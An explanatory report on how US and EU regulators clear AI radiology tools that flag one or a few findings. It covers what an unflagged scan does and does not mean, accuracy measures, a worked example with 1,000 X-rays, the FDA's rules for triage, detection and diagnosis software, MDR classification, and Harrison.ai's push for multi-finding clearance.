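# How regulators should treat AI medical devices approved for a single finding

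## What a single-finding AI tool reports and what its silence means

Artificial intelligence (AI) software now analyses many hospital X-rays, CT scans and other images. Much of it is trained to recognise one condition, such as a collapsed lung, bleeding in the brain or a blocked artery, and a regulator approves it for that condition alone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices in the United States, and the European Union has its own system. Both start from the intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for.

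A single-finding tool leaves most of the image unassessed. If a tool for collapsed lung flags nothing on a chest X-ray, that result applies only to collapsed lung, and even there it can be wrong. The same X-ray could show pneumonia, a tumour, a broken rib or an enlarged heart, but a busy clinician may still assume the whole image is clear. Regulators could favour broader tools, require clearer labels or closer monitoring, or rely on the clinician, who has to read the image anyway. Which response makes sense depends a good deal on what the tools display.

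### From the X-ray machine to the reading list

The South Korean company Lunit makes a chest X-ray tool for emergency departments, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, and sells it only in the United States. Lunit lists two targets: pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse, and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid in the same space. It is therefore strictly a small multi-finding tool, but its output is as bare as that of any single-finding tool. The FDA's summary of the device, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, describes how it works step by step.

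A technologist takes a frontal chest X-ray of an adult. The image goes to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores images for clinicians to open. Lunit's software receives a copy, removes the patient's identifying information and runs its algorithm. About 20 seconds later, it sends either "flag" or "(blank)" to the worklist, the list of scans waiting for a reader. It draws nothing on the image. Radiologists can open the flagged scans first. They still read the blank ones, in the routine order.

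A blank result therefore carries very little information. It looks the same whether the chest is healthy or has a large tumour, and whether the case was clearly negative or fell just short of the algorithm's threshold. The algorithm may even have found a target, because users can switch off notifications for either of the two.

Aidoc, an Israeli company, sells a pneumothorax tool called BriefCase, which the FDA cleared in March 2022 (K214043). Innolitics' *BriefCase* record describes a separate desktop window that lists only the suspect cases, one to a line. Hovering over a line opens a small, low-quality preview without any marks. When the tool doesn't flag a scan, it reports nothing, and the scan is simply missing from the list. Besides radiologists, Aidoc's product sheet, *BriefCase-Triage for Pneumothorax*, names emergency physicians, lung specialists, critical care physicians and internal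 medicine physicians as intended users. Some of these physicians may well look at an X-ray, and notice that no alert has come, before a radiologist has reported on it.

Silence also affects the order of reading. FDA scientists modelled this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In the model of Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, radiologists without a tool read scans in order of arrival, apart from emergencies. With a tool, they read every flagged scan before any unflagged one. The average wait for a patient who has the target condition is then

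W = Se × W₊ + (1 − Se) × W₋

where Se is the share of true cases that the tool flags, W₊ is the average wait for flagged scans and W₋ the average wait for unflagged ones. For a single radiologist in a busy hospital, with a tool that flags 95% of true cases, the model gives an average saving of about 36 minutes. That saving comes entirely from the flagged cases. A patient whose pneumothorax the tool misses waits in the slowest group, together with the patients who have some other illness. Manufacturers stress that their software never lowers a scan's priority, as the Innolitics record for a competing pneumothorax tool from the Australian company Annalise.ai puts it. That is accurate about the priority setting, but a scan that others overtake still waits longer.

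### Triage, detection and diagnosis tools

The Lunit, Aidoc and Annalise.ai products are all triage tools (CADt, for computer-aided triage). Under the FDA's definition, a triage tool notifies clinicians that a scan may be urgent, but does not mark a location in the image or remove any scan from the reading list. The tool flags a scan, or doesn't, before anyone has opened it. Newer triage tools can check for more conditions. In March 2026 the FDA cleared an Aidoc product that checks CT scans for four conditions, including pneumothorax and fluid around the heart, and flags each one separately. If no flag appears, that result applies only to those four conditions.

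The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for makers of detection software (CADe), describes products that mark, highlight or otherwise direct attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal. Such a tool might circle possible nodules on a chest X-ray. The tool's silence is an unmarked image, which the clinician may see while still deciding what the image shows. The guidance lists the user's knowledge of which abnormalities the software marks as a factor that may affect performance.

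Diagnosis tools (CADx) characterise a suspicious finding, for example by scoring how likely a breast lump is to be cancerous. They usually produce a score or a category, so the closest equivalent to silence is a low score, which applies to the finding the software assessed. Some products combine detection with diagnosis.

### How developers measure accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the target condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. The FDA guidance calls this second group "normal patients" and explains that normal means without the disease, condition or abnormality in question. A patient with severe pneumonia but no pneumothorax therefore counts as "normal" when a pneumothorax tool is tested.

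Sensitivity and specificity describe how the tool performs when the patient's true condition is known, but a clinician looking at a blank result needs to know how far to trust it. The negative predictive value measures this as the share of unflagged scans that are free of the target condition. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that show the condition. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, both predictive values depend directly on how common the condition is among the patients scanned.

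Developers obtain these figures from a standalone study, which tests the software on its own against an agreed diagnosis for each image. For BriefCase, Aidoc ran the algorithm on 619 chest X-rays from five sites, 139 with pneumothorax and 480 without. Two radiologists judged whether each image showed a pneumothorax, and a third decided when they disagreed. Innolitics reports a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8%.

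A tool's measured sensitivity depends on the images used to test it. Lunit's algorithm caught 96.1% of pneumothoraces in the company's internal test but 88.9% in a test on images from a US government dataset and from Indian hospitals. Pneumothoraces are harder still to detect on X-rays of patients lying on their backs. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, which used CT scans to establish whether a pneumothorax was present, reports that a standalone algorithm had a sensitivity of 61.0% on such X-rays, and 44.9% for small pneumothoraces.

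In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software, and the difference in their performance shows what the software adds. If they read the same images twice, the FDA guidance recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't answer from memory. *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes a study of Chest-CAD, a detection tool for chest X-rays, in which 24 clinicians read 238 cases with and without the tool. The developer also tested the software alone on 20,000 cases.

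Reader studies are the usual test for detection and diagnosis tools, according to RAPS's *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*. Triage tools commonly reach the market on standalone accuracy and speed of notification, and Innolitics lists no reader study for Lunit's triage tool. The evidence for its clearance therefore covers how often a blank result is correct for two conditions, but not how radiologists read a scan with a blank result beside it. Reader studies can leave a similar gap, because the FDA's guidance is for developers to score readers on the abnormalities the tool marks. A trial of a nodule detector therefore need not record whether readers missed a fracture.

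### The two errors that silence can hide

A pneumothorax tool can leave an abnormality unreported in two ways. It can fail to flag a pneumothorax, which is a false negative, or it can omit an out-of-scope finding, which is an abnormality it has no approval to report. Either may result in a delayed or missed diagnosis. A false negative lowers the tool's sensitivity, whereas not reporting an out-of-scope finding counts as a correct negative and raises its specificity.

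Aidoc's own test shows how common such cases can be. To check that its negative cases resembled ordinary patients, the company searched the radiology reports of scans without pneumothorax for other disease. It found none in 60.8% of them. Another 26.4% showed some other lung disease, 3.4% showed heart disease and 2.0% showed pneumonia. For all of these patients, the correct output was no flag. Innolitics reports the same convention in Lunit's internal test, where "negative" included images with findings other than the target. The convention is reasonable, since nobody should mark down a pneumothorax tool for not flagging pneumonia. But a specificity of 90.8% does not mean that the negative scans showed healthy chests.

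The two errors also need different remedies. A manufacturer can reduce false negatives with a better algorithm or a lower flagging threshold, but even a perfect pneumothorax algorithm would not flag an image that showed a tumour and no pneumothorax.

A missed finding can be hard to distinguish from an out-of-scope one, because a tool may cover less than the name of its target suggests. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) is a letter to health care providers about triage tools for blockages in the large arteries of the brain, a common cause of stroke. The letter warns that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage, that the tools cannot rule one out, and that a given product may not cover every artery in the skull. If a clot sits in an artery outside the product's design, the stroke doctor will call it a miss even though it is out of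 scope by the manufacturer's definition.

### A worked example with 1,000 X-rays

This example compares the relative size of the two errors for a pneumothorax tool that has the accuracy of K214043 and reads 1,000 chest X-rays. It assumes that 20 of the X-rays show a pneumothorax, that another 150 show a different important finding, and that the tool falsely flags X-rays with other diseases at its usual rate of 9.2%.

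| What the X-ray shows | Number | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| A different important finding | 150 | 14 | 136 |
| Neither | 830 | 76 | 754 |
| Total | 1,000 | 109 | 891 |

Of the 891 scans on which the tool is silent, about one has a pneumothorax. The negative predictive value is 99.9%, so a clinician who takes silence to mean "probably no pneumothorax" will almost always be right. But about 136 of these scans (15%) show something else important, and a clinician who takes silence to mean "nothing wrong here" will be wrong about them. A clinician is still supposed to read every scan, so these are not missed diagnoses, but false reassurance could do harm in these cases.

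The 99.9% figure is less impressive than people tend to think, because pneumothorax is rare in this group and a program that never flagged anything would score 98%. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* shows the effect in real patients, 2.0% of whom had a pneumothorax. As the researchers raised the threshold for a positive result, the software's sensitivity fell from 70% to 30%, but its negative predictive value stayed at 99%. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes an emergency department sample in which the AI found three of four pneumothoraces and still had a negative predictive value of 99.7%. The review concludes that a negative AI result cannot by itself exclude significant findings.

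The assumed prevalences are plausible, though the one for other findings is probably low for a hospital. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* reports that only 0.38% of its emergency patients had a pneumothorax, while 14.3% had a lung opacity and 9.1% a pleural effusion. In a Danish study of 2,040 consecutive chest X-rays, reported by Healthcare in Europe, 32.8% showed at least one of pneumothorax, pleural effusion and airspace disease (the clouding that pneumonia can cause). If 300 of the 1,000 X-rays showed another important finding, about 272 of them would go unflagged, making up 31% of all unflagged scans.

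The third premise is the least certain, since other lung disease could plausibly trigger false flags from a pneumothorax algorithm more often than a healthy lung does. This would change the result little, because even at a false-flag rate of 18.4%, twice the usual rate, about 122 of the 150 scans would still go unflagged, and they would make up 14% of all unflagged scans.

Changing the threshold does not help much either. Annalise.ai's tool has three settings, and Innolitics gives the accuracy of each. On the same 1,000 X-rays, the setting that favours specificity (89.1% sensitivity, 95.7% specificity) would miss about two pneumothoraces and leave about 144 of the 150 other findings unflagged. The setting that favours sensitivity (96.6% sensitivity, 84.1% specificity) would miss fewer than one pneumothorax on average and leave about 126 of the other findings unflagged. It would flag the other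 24, but wrongly, as pneumothorax.

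## How the FDA and the European Union decide what a tool may look for

The FDA and the EU both let the manufacturer choose an imaging tool's intended use, and reviewers then check the evidence for that use. Neither limits a tool to one finding, so a company can ask to cover more if it can show that the tool works for each of them. The two systems differ in how much proof they require and in how often the company must return for another review.

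### From intended use to clearance

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes, from low risk (class I) to high risk (class III). Most AI devices fall into class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Class II devices usually reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, named after a section of the federal law on food, drugs and devices.

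The manufacturer first states the intended use. An FDA form headed "Indications for Use" records which findings the tool looks for, on what kind of image, for which users and in which patients. The manufacturer then chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and argues that its product is substantially equivalent. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010) sets out the legal test. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it also has the same technology, it passes. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the difference raises no new questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Two companies' algorithms are never identical, so in practice makers of imaging AI submit test results.

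The FDA also writes special controls for each type of class II device, and a product must satisfy these as well as match its predicate. If nothing on the market is similar enough to serve as a predicate, the company can file a De Novo request, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, explains that once the FDA grants the request, later products can name that device as their predicate.

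The FDA "clears" a device through a successful 510(k), which ends with a letter that finds the device substantially equivalent to an older product and allows the company to sell it. In US law, approval applies to class III devices, for which the manufacturer files a premarket approval application supported by clinical evidence, although in everyday speech people call cleared devices "approved" too. A company may not present a clearance as official approval, and the clearance letters cite a rule on "misbranding by reference to premarket notification". By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices, 1,376 of them through the 510(k) route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

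Clearance is still more than a formality. The FDA says in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* that it bases every such decision on safety and effectiveness, and that a review may include clinical data. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency looked back over several years of clearances under one product code for image-reading software. It found that it had put each of those submissions on hold at some point, always partly because of problems with the performance testing.

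### What the four US regulations require

US law divides image-reading software by what it does with a finding. Four regulations cover the tools discussed here, and their current text is in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations.

| Regulation | Type of tool | What the manufacturer must show | Evidence about readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 892.2060 | Diagnosis (CADx), for lesions suspicious of cancer | Readers perform better with the device; standalone results | Required |
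| 21 CFR 892.2070 | Detection (CADe) | Readers perform better with the device; standalone performance | Required, but the choice of test is open |
| 21 CFR 892.2080 | Triage (CADt) | Effective triage, such as a shorter time to review; standalone results | Not required |
| 21 CFR 892.2090 | Combined detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Users detect or diagnose better with the device; standalone accuracy, including location where the tool marks one | Required, with readers who match the intended users |

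The rule for diagnosis tools requires results showing that the device improves reader performance in the intended population. It never uses the words "reader study", but a manufacturer could hardly produce such results without having clinicians read cases. The rule for detection tools has the same requirement, but it lists standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies as possible methods, "as applicable". That leaves the FDA some room to accept less than a full reader study, for instance when a company updates a product it has already tested with readers. Detection software for breast cancer, lung nodules and tooth decay moved into class II only in January 2020, according to Ridley's report at the time, *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*.

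The rule for combined tools, in its current form since June 2025, is the most exact of the four. The readers in the study must resemble the intended users in training, certification and years of experience, so a company that wants to sell a fracture tool to emergency physicians can't rely on a study of specialist bone radiologists. The test images must represent ordinary patients, and the manufacturer may add cases only to get enough from important subgroups.

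Triage tools have a lighter burden. The manufacturer must show "effective triage", and the regulation gives improved time to review as an example. In practice, a company can meet this requirement with accuracy figures and a measurement of how quickly the software sends a notification. For one Annalise.ai chest X-ray product, the company ran 303 positive cases through the software on its own premises and measured an average of 42.3 seconds from start to notification, according to the FDA's published summary (2025). The FDA accepted this, together with the standalone accuracy, as evidence of effective triage, without requiring the company to measure how soon a radiologist opened the scan.

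In return for lighter evidence requirements, a triage tool is allowed to display very little. One of the FDA's two product codes for triage software covers devices that give no information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification". If a company wants its collapsed-lung tool to outline the collapsed lung, the tool falls under a different regulation, and the company has to show that the tool helps readers. The blank on the worklist is partly a result of this trade. A company can reach the market sooner with a tool that displays less, but clinicians then see less on the screen about what the software looked for.

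None of the four regulations sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity. The manufacturer proposes how it will judge its tool, and FDA reviewers decide whether the results are good enough.

### Why Annalise added findings one clearance at a time

Annalise.ai belongs to Harrison.ai, another Australian company. Harrison.ai obtained its first US clearance in 2022 and has received eight since then, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The FDA publishes a summary of each clearance, so readers can trace how the scope of the Annalise Enterprise software grew.

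In March 2023 the FDA cleared a version of Annalise's chest X-ray tool for vertebral compression fracture, in which a bone of the spine collapses. The predicate was the company's earlier tool for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung (K213941), which runs on the same kind of X-ray. The two conditions have little in common medically, but in its submission, as reproduced by Innolitics, Annalise described the intended use as the same because both products notify clinicians of a suspected finding so that they can reorder a worklist. The two statements of use differed "only in the clinical conditions of interest". Annalise also cited another company's spinal fracture tool to support the comparison.

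Finding a predicate was therefore fairly easy, and the work was in the testing. Annalise collected 589 new chest X-rays from four US hospital networks, 272 with a fracture and 317 without. At least two radiologists judged each image, for a total of at least 1,178 readings for a single finding. Fractures made up 46% of the set, far more than among a hospital's ordinary chest X-rays, so the company must have searched for them. Such a search takes longer for rarer conditions. The review lasted 243 days, and the statement of use excluded "anomalies other than vertebral compression fracture".

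Annalise could not have switched on fracture detection in the product it was already selling without filing a new 510(k). A manufacturer must file one before it significantly changes a device or its intended use (National Academies, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, 2011). If software already recognises many findings internally, the company must therefore pay for a test set and a review before it can show each one to US users.

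A company can include several findings in one submission. In April 2023 the FDA (2023) cleared an Annalise tool for brain CT that covers four groups of bleeding, with a competitor's product as the predicate. Under the statement of use, the four are "intended to be used together as one device". Combining the findings did not reduce the testing, however. The company assessed four separate groups of patients, with 1,485 cases on thin-slice scans and 1,878 on thicker slices, and reported sensitivity and specificity for each group of bleeding.

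In April 2025 the FDA also grouped the chest X-ray findings under one clearance (K250831), which covers pneumothorax, tension pneumothorax (a form that puts dangerous pressure on the heart), pleural effusion, vertebral compression fracture and pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen). This time Annalise tested accuracy by running an updated algorithm on 3,252 cases from three earlier submissions, without gathering new images. Based on the submission number, the company filed in 2025, so the review took less than four months, compared with eight for the fracture tool alone. The published summary concludes that the device triages "non-contrast brain CT studies", which seems to be wording left over from the 2023 brain submission.

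Between the 2023 and 2025 summaries, the algorithm's sensitivity for vertebral fracture rose from 85.3% to 92.6% at a specificity of 90.9%. This gain calls for some caution, because a company that tests successive versions on the same images can unintentionally tune its software to them. The training images were separate from the test images, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

The sequence suggests that most of the cost of a broad US tool comes from proving each finding for the first time. Once a company has a test set for every finding, combining the findings in one tool is quick. It makes commercial sense to start with one urgent condition, sell that tool and add others later. Harrison.ai has argued that the burden is too heavy and, in a petition to the FDA described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, that manufacturers often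 cut their products down for the US market. The company has an obvious interest in that argument. In April 2026, the FDA refused the exemption Harrison.ai wanted.

The agency suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans instead. In such a plan, the company describes future changes to its software and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The company can then make those changes without another submission. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices in one count of 2025 clearances had such a plan. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found that 12 of 86 authorisations from April to June 2026 mentioned one. These plans suit retraining and improvements in accuracy, but they are a doubtful way to add a new disease because, under FDA guidance, planned changes should stay within the device's intended use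 and, generally, its existing indications.

The FDA also clears broader tools. In September 2026, DeepHealth, a US company, obtained a 510(k) clearance for a tool that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The tool uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Foundation models may make it cheaper to build a tool for many findings, but developers still need labelled cases to test it.

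### The European route

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the manufacturer defines a device's intended purpose in its label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation, and works out the risk class from that purpose. The MDR has no predicates, no separate rules for triage, detection and diagnosis tools, and no central agency that clears devices.

The EU sorts medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* explains that the requirements become stricter with each class. Above class I, a software manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the company's quality system and examines its technical documentation, though for classes IIa and IIb it may examine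 the documentation for only a sample of the company's products. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

Rule 11 of the MDR determines the class of most medical software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A literal reading would put a pneumothorax tool in class III, since a missed tension pneumothorax can kill. Under EU guidance, the class also depends on how far the software drives the decision, so a triage tool that leaves the diagnosis to a clinician would more likely be in class IIb.

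When several parts of the rules apply to a device, the strictest one determines its class. A chest X-ray tool that looks for ten findings is therefore classified by the most dangerous one. This could deter a company from adding a life-threatening condition to a tool for minor ones. But if a tool already covers pneumothorax, adding rib fractures or an enlarged heart is unlikely to raise its class.

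The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation, a documented assessment of whether the device performs as claimed and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. For software, EU guidance calls for evidence that the output corresponds to a real medical condition, that the algorithm processes images accurately and reliably, and that the product gives clinically useful results for its intended users and patients. The evidence can come from the manufacturer's own studies, published research or data on an equivalent device. The MDR requires the manufacturer to justify the amount of evidence, but it has no counterpart to the US rules that require readers to perform better with the device than without it.

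This makes broad chest X-ray tools easier to market in Europe. A company can include all of a tool's findings in one intended purpose and have them assessed together. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* describes hChestXR, a Turkish product with a CE mark under the MDR, which reports seven findings from a single analysis. Lunit's US triage tool flags two conditions, whereas the Lunit INSIGHT CXR software in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports ten, each with a score and a map of its location.

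In the European Union, Rule 11 has moved most medical software out of class I, where manufacturers can certify their own products, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). To use evidence from another product, a company must show technical, biological and clinical equivalence and have sufficient access to the underlying data. Companies also need evidence for every finding they claim, and must take any significant change to a certified product back to the notified body.

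Outsiders can see much less of that evidence in the European Union than in the United States. The FDA's summaries give the number of test cases and the accuracy for each Annalise finding. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so a class IIa or IIb chest X-ray tool can list ten findings without a public account of how well the company tested each one. Some manufacturers publish studies voluntarily. The wider scope of European products shows that notified bodies accept broad claims, but it is weak evidence that companies have proved their tools' accuracy on all ten findings as thoroughly as Annalise had to for one.

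### Changes to the MDR in 2025 and 2026

The European route may soon change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), put forward on 16 December, would amend the MDR, including Rule 11, and the EU AI Act's list of related product laws. A Commission official told RAPS that the change to Rule 11 was meant to align the class of software more closely with clinical risk.

Lawyers disagree about how much this would change. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision* predicts that significantly more software could fall into class I. The Solicitors Journal article *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical device software will remain in class IIa or higher. The disagreement probably matters little for tools that look for a collapsed lung or bleeding in the brain. These conditions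 are life-threatening, so a rule that follows clinical risk more closely would give regulators no reason to exempt the tools from independent review.

Two other amendments could matter more for scope. Certificates now last at most five years, and the proposal would generally replace that limit with periodic reviews. It would also let a manufacturer and its notified body agree on a change control plan, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). If notified bodies accepted plans that included new findings, a company could expand what a tool looks for without a full reassessment each time.

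None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and national health ministers have agreed their own common position. The TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the association of German testing companies, warns that the ministers' version would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Some of the association's members are notified bodies, so they would also lose business. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a single text, and the existing Rule 11 applies until they do.

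### How many radiology AI devices there are

Carey reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025. AuntMinnie's report lists 1,430 AI devices by the end of that year, 1,094 of them in radiology. IntuitionLabs counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's public list as updated in September 2026. Of the 181 with decision dates in the first half of 2026, 135 were in radiology, which brings the radiology total to roughly 1,230. Counts for the same year vary, partly because the FDA adds some devices to the list long after clearing them.

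Most of these products are not single-finding tools. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* examined 952 AI devices, 723 of them in radiology. Among the radiology devices, 268 were in the product codes for image processing, 73 were X-ray tomography systems and 54 were ultrasound systems. These three groups make up 55% of the radiology devices, and many of them sharpen images, take measurements or help run a scanner rather than look for disease. Well under 1,230 tools therefore flag, mark or score a finding.

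Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA issued 140 clearances for 104 AI products that triage, detect or diagnose. Triage tools, which have the lightest evidence rule, made up 59% of the products. That rule is probably not the only reason they were so common, since stroke and brain bleeding are natural targets for software that saves time.

For Europe, researchers have to rely on product databases. In an earlier count, *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* found 214 AI products with a CE mark and 229 with FDA clearance. These similar totals don't show differences in scope, because a European tool that looks for ten findings and a US tool that looks for one each count as a single product.

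### What manufacturers do not have to test

Neither route requires a manufacturer to test how clinicians read the rest of an image when the tool flags nothing. Makers of triage tools don't have to test them with clinicians, and makers of detection and diagnosis tools have to show an improvement only at the task the tool is for.

The US rules come closest to addressing the problem when they cover patients with more than one disease. All four require enough test cases from important subgroups, and they list "concomitant diseases" or, for triage tools, "associated diseases" as examples. A pneumothorax tool should therefore be tested on some X-rays that also show pneumonia, to check whether it still recognises the pneumothorax. No regulation requires the company to test whether a radiologist who sees no flag still notices the pneumonia.

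European clinical evaluation has the same gap, because it follows the intended purpose. However, the MDR requires manufacturers to assess the risks of user error and foreseeable misuse, and the US rules call for a hazard analysis of the software. A careful company might list false reassurance as a hazard and study it, and the FDA or a notified body could ask for such a study. The Annalise summaries don't describe one. Instead, the company specifies in the statement of use that nobody should use the results to rule out a finding.

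Combinations of findings also go untested. The 2025 Annalise summary reports accuracy separately for each of the five conditions, but not how often a patient with none of them would receive at least one flag. A hospital can also run tools from several companies on the same scan, and each company tests only its own. Nobody has to check whether radiologists search an image less carefully when three tools have flagged nothing than when they have no tools at all.

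The usual route to market also doesn't require evidence that patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked the FDA's AI devices to trial registers and published research. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and 3 had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search could have missed unregistered studies, and some devices, such as software that sharpens images, wouldn't be expected to have an outcome trial. Even so, if diagnoses have been delayed because a tool didn't flag a finding it wasn't approved to look for, the evidence that companies file to get on the market probably wouldn't show it.

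## The case for approving many findings together

An obvious way to fill the gaps left by single-finding tools is to approve tools that look for many conditions. Harrison.ai, which makes the Annalise products, has urged the FDA to take this approach, with support from Lunit and from Quibim, a Spanish maker of imaging software. The companies argue that software should review the whole image, as radiologists do, and that US regulation is a large part of why it often doesn't.

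### A second pair of eyes

In Rajan's interview, *Harrison.Ai CEO Says Radiologists Need Evidence, Not AI Hype*, the company's chief executive, Aengus Tran, points out that no radiologist opens a chest X-ray intending to check only for pneumonia. They look at the lungs, heart, bones and soft tissue together. Tran says software that flagged one or two findings would be "a very expensive highlighter", because the radiologist would still have to check for everything else.

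In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, a broader tool could leave far fewer important findings unflagged. The pneumothorax tool did not flag 137 X-rays that showed either a pneumothorax or another important finding. Suppose a broader tool also covers the conditions in 120 of the 150 X-rays with another important finding, and flags 90% of those 120. It would fail to flag the other 12, one X-ray with a pneumothorax, and about 27 with conditions outside its scope, which reduces the total from 137 to about 40.

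Harrison.ai says on its US product page, *Comprehensive Care*, that radiologists had failed to report 11.5% of the vertebral compression fractures its software detected. A doctor who orders a chest X-ray for a cough is unlikely to be thinking about the spine, so a broad tool should help with this kind of finding. The company is also developing software that drafts full radiology reports. In internal tests on 14 findings that would call for action, the drafts included on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The FDA has not cleared that product. Neither figure measures how many false findings the software also produced, and the fracture figure comes from unpublished company data.

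Another argument for approving many findings together is access. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and describes rural hospitals where an X-ray taken at night may wait much longer for a reading. A tool that covers more of the image is more useful there. But clinicians in these hospitals are also the most likely to act on the absence of a flag before a radiologist has looked at the image.

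### What the software covers in each market

Harrison.ai publishes its European figures in *Radiology Solutions* and its US figures on the *Comprehensive Care* page.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 5 findings | 124 findings |
| Head CT without contrast dye | 8 findings | 130 findings |
| Chest CT | None | 167 features |
| Authorisation | Nine 510(k) clearances | CE mark, class IIb |
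| Function | Triage and notification | Help with interpretation, including the location of findings |

The five US chest findings are the ones in the 2025 Annalise clearance. The eight on head CT are four types of bleeding, a blockage that makes fluid build up in the brain (obstructive hydrocephalus), brain tissue damaged by a stroke (acute infarct), swelling, and pressure that displaces the brain. Harrison.ai needed nine submissions to cover these 13 indications, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Clearance for Acute Infarct Triage on Non-Contrast CT Brain* (2026). The ninth was cleared only in March 2026. In Europe, according to *Annalise CXR is CE marked for use in the UK and Europe*, the company had a CE mark for its 124-finding chest X-ray product within its first year of business. It later obtained one under the stricter MDR.

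The United States is the exception among the company's markets. Tran told Rajan that the chest X-ray model looks for the same 125 findings in Hong Kong, Queensland and Delhi, and that the company has registrations in the UK, Australia and India.

These counts overstate the difference somewhat. The single US indication for acute infarct covers six patterns of stroke damage, which another company might list as six findings. Harrison.ai's own totals also vary. Tran mentions more than 200 features on chest CT, while the product page lists 167. Still, in the United States, the company's chest X-ray tool can't alert anyone to pneumonia or a suspected tumour. It also can't mark a finding's location there, so even a US clearance for triage of all 124 findings would not give American radiologists the product that Europeans use.

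Hospitals abroad have adopted the broad version on a large scale. Harrison.ai says that its software processes more than 35% of all chest X-rays in NHS England and that every public emergency department in Hong Kong uses it. This suggests that clinicians find a tool that covers more than 100 findings workable, but it doesn't show that they miss fewer findings when they use it.

### The October 2025 petition

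On October 21, 2025, the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai to let some companies launch radiology tools without a new 510(k). US law lets the FDA exempt class II devices from this requirement if it decides that a 510(k) isn't needed to assure their safety and effectiveness. The petition covered triage, detection, diagnosis and combined tools, under six product codes, according to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025). Harrison.ai estimated in *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* that these codes account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

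A manufacturer would have qualified by holding one earlier clearance of the right kind. A triage clearance would have counted only towards further triage tools. A clearance for detection, diagnosis or both would have counted towards all three of these types, because Harrison.ai considered their special controls "largely aligned", AuntMinnie reports.

Under these terms, a company with a cleared triage tool for pneumothorax could have added pneumonia as soon as it judged its own tests good enough. A company with a cleared detector for lung nodules could have launched software that scores breast lesions for cancer, which is a different task on a different kind of image. Harrison.ai would have gained less than one might expect, because it markets all 13 of its US indications as triage. It would have needed a 510(k) for a detection or diagnosis tool before it could launch in the US the version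 that marks findings on the image.

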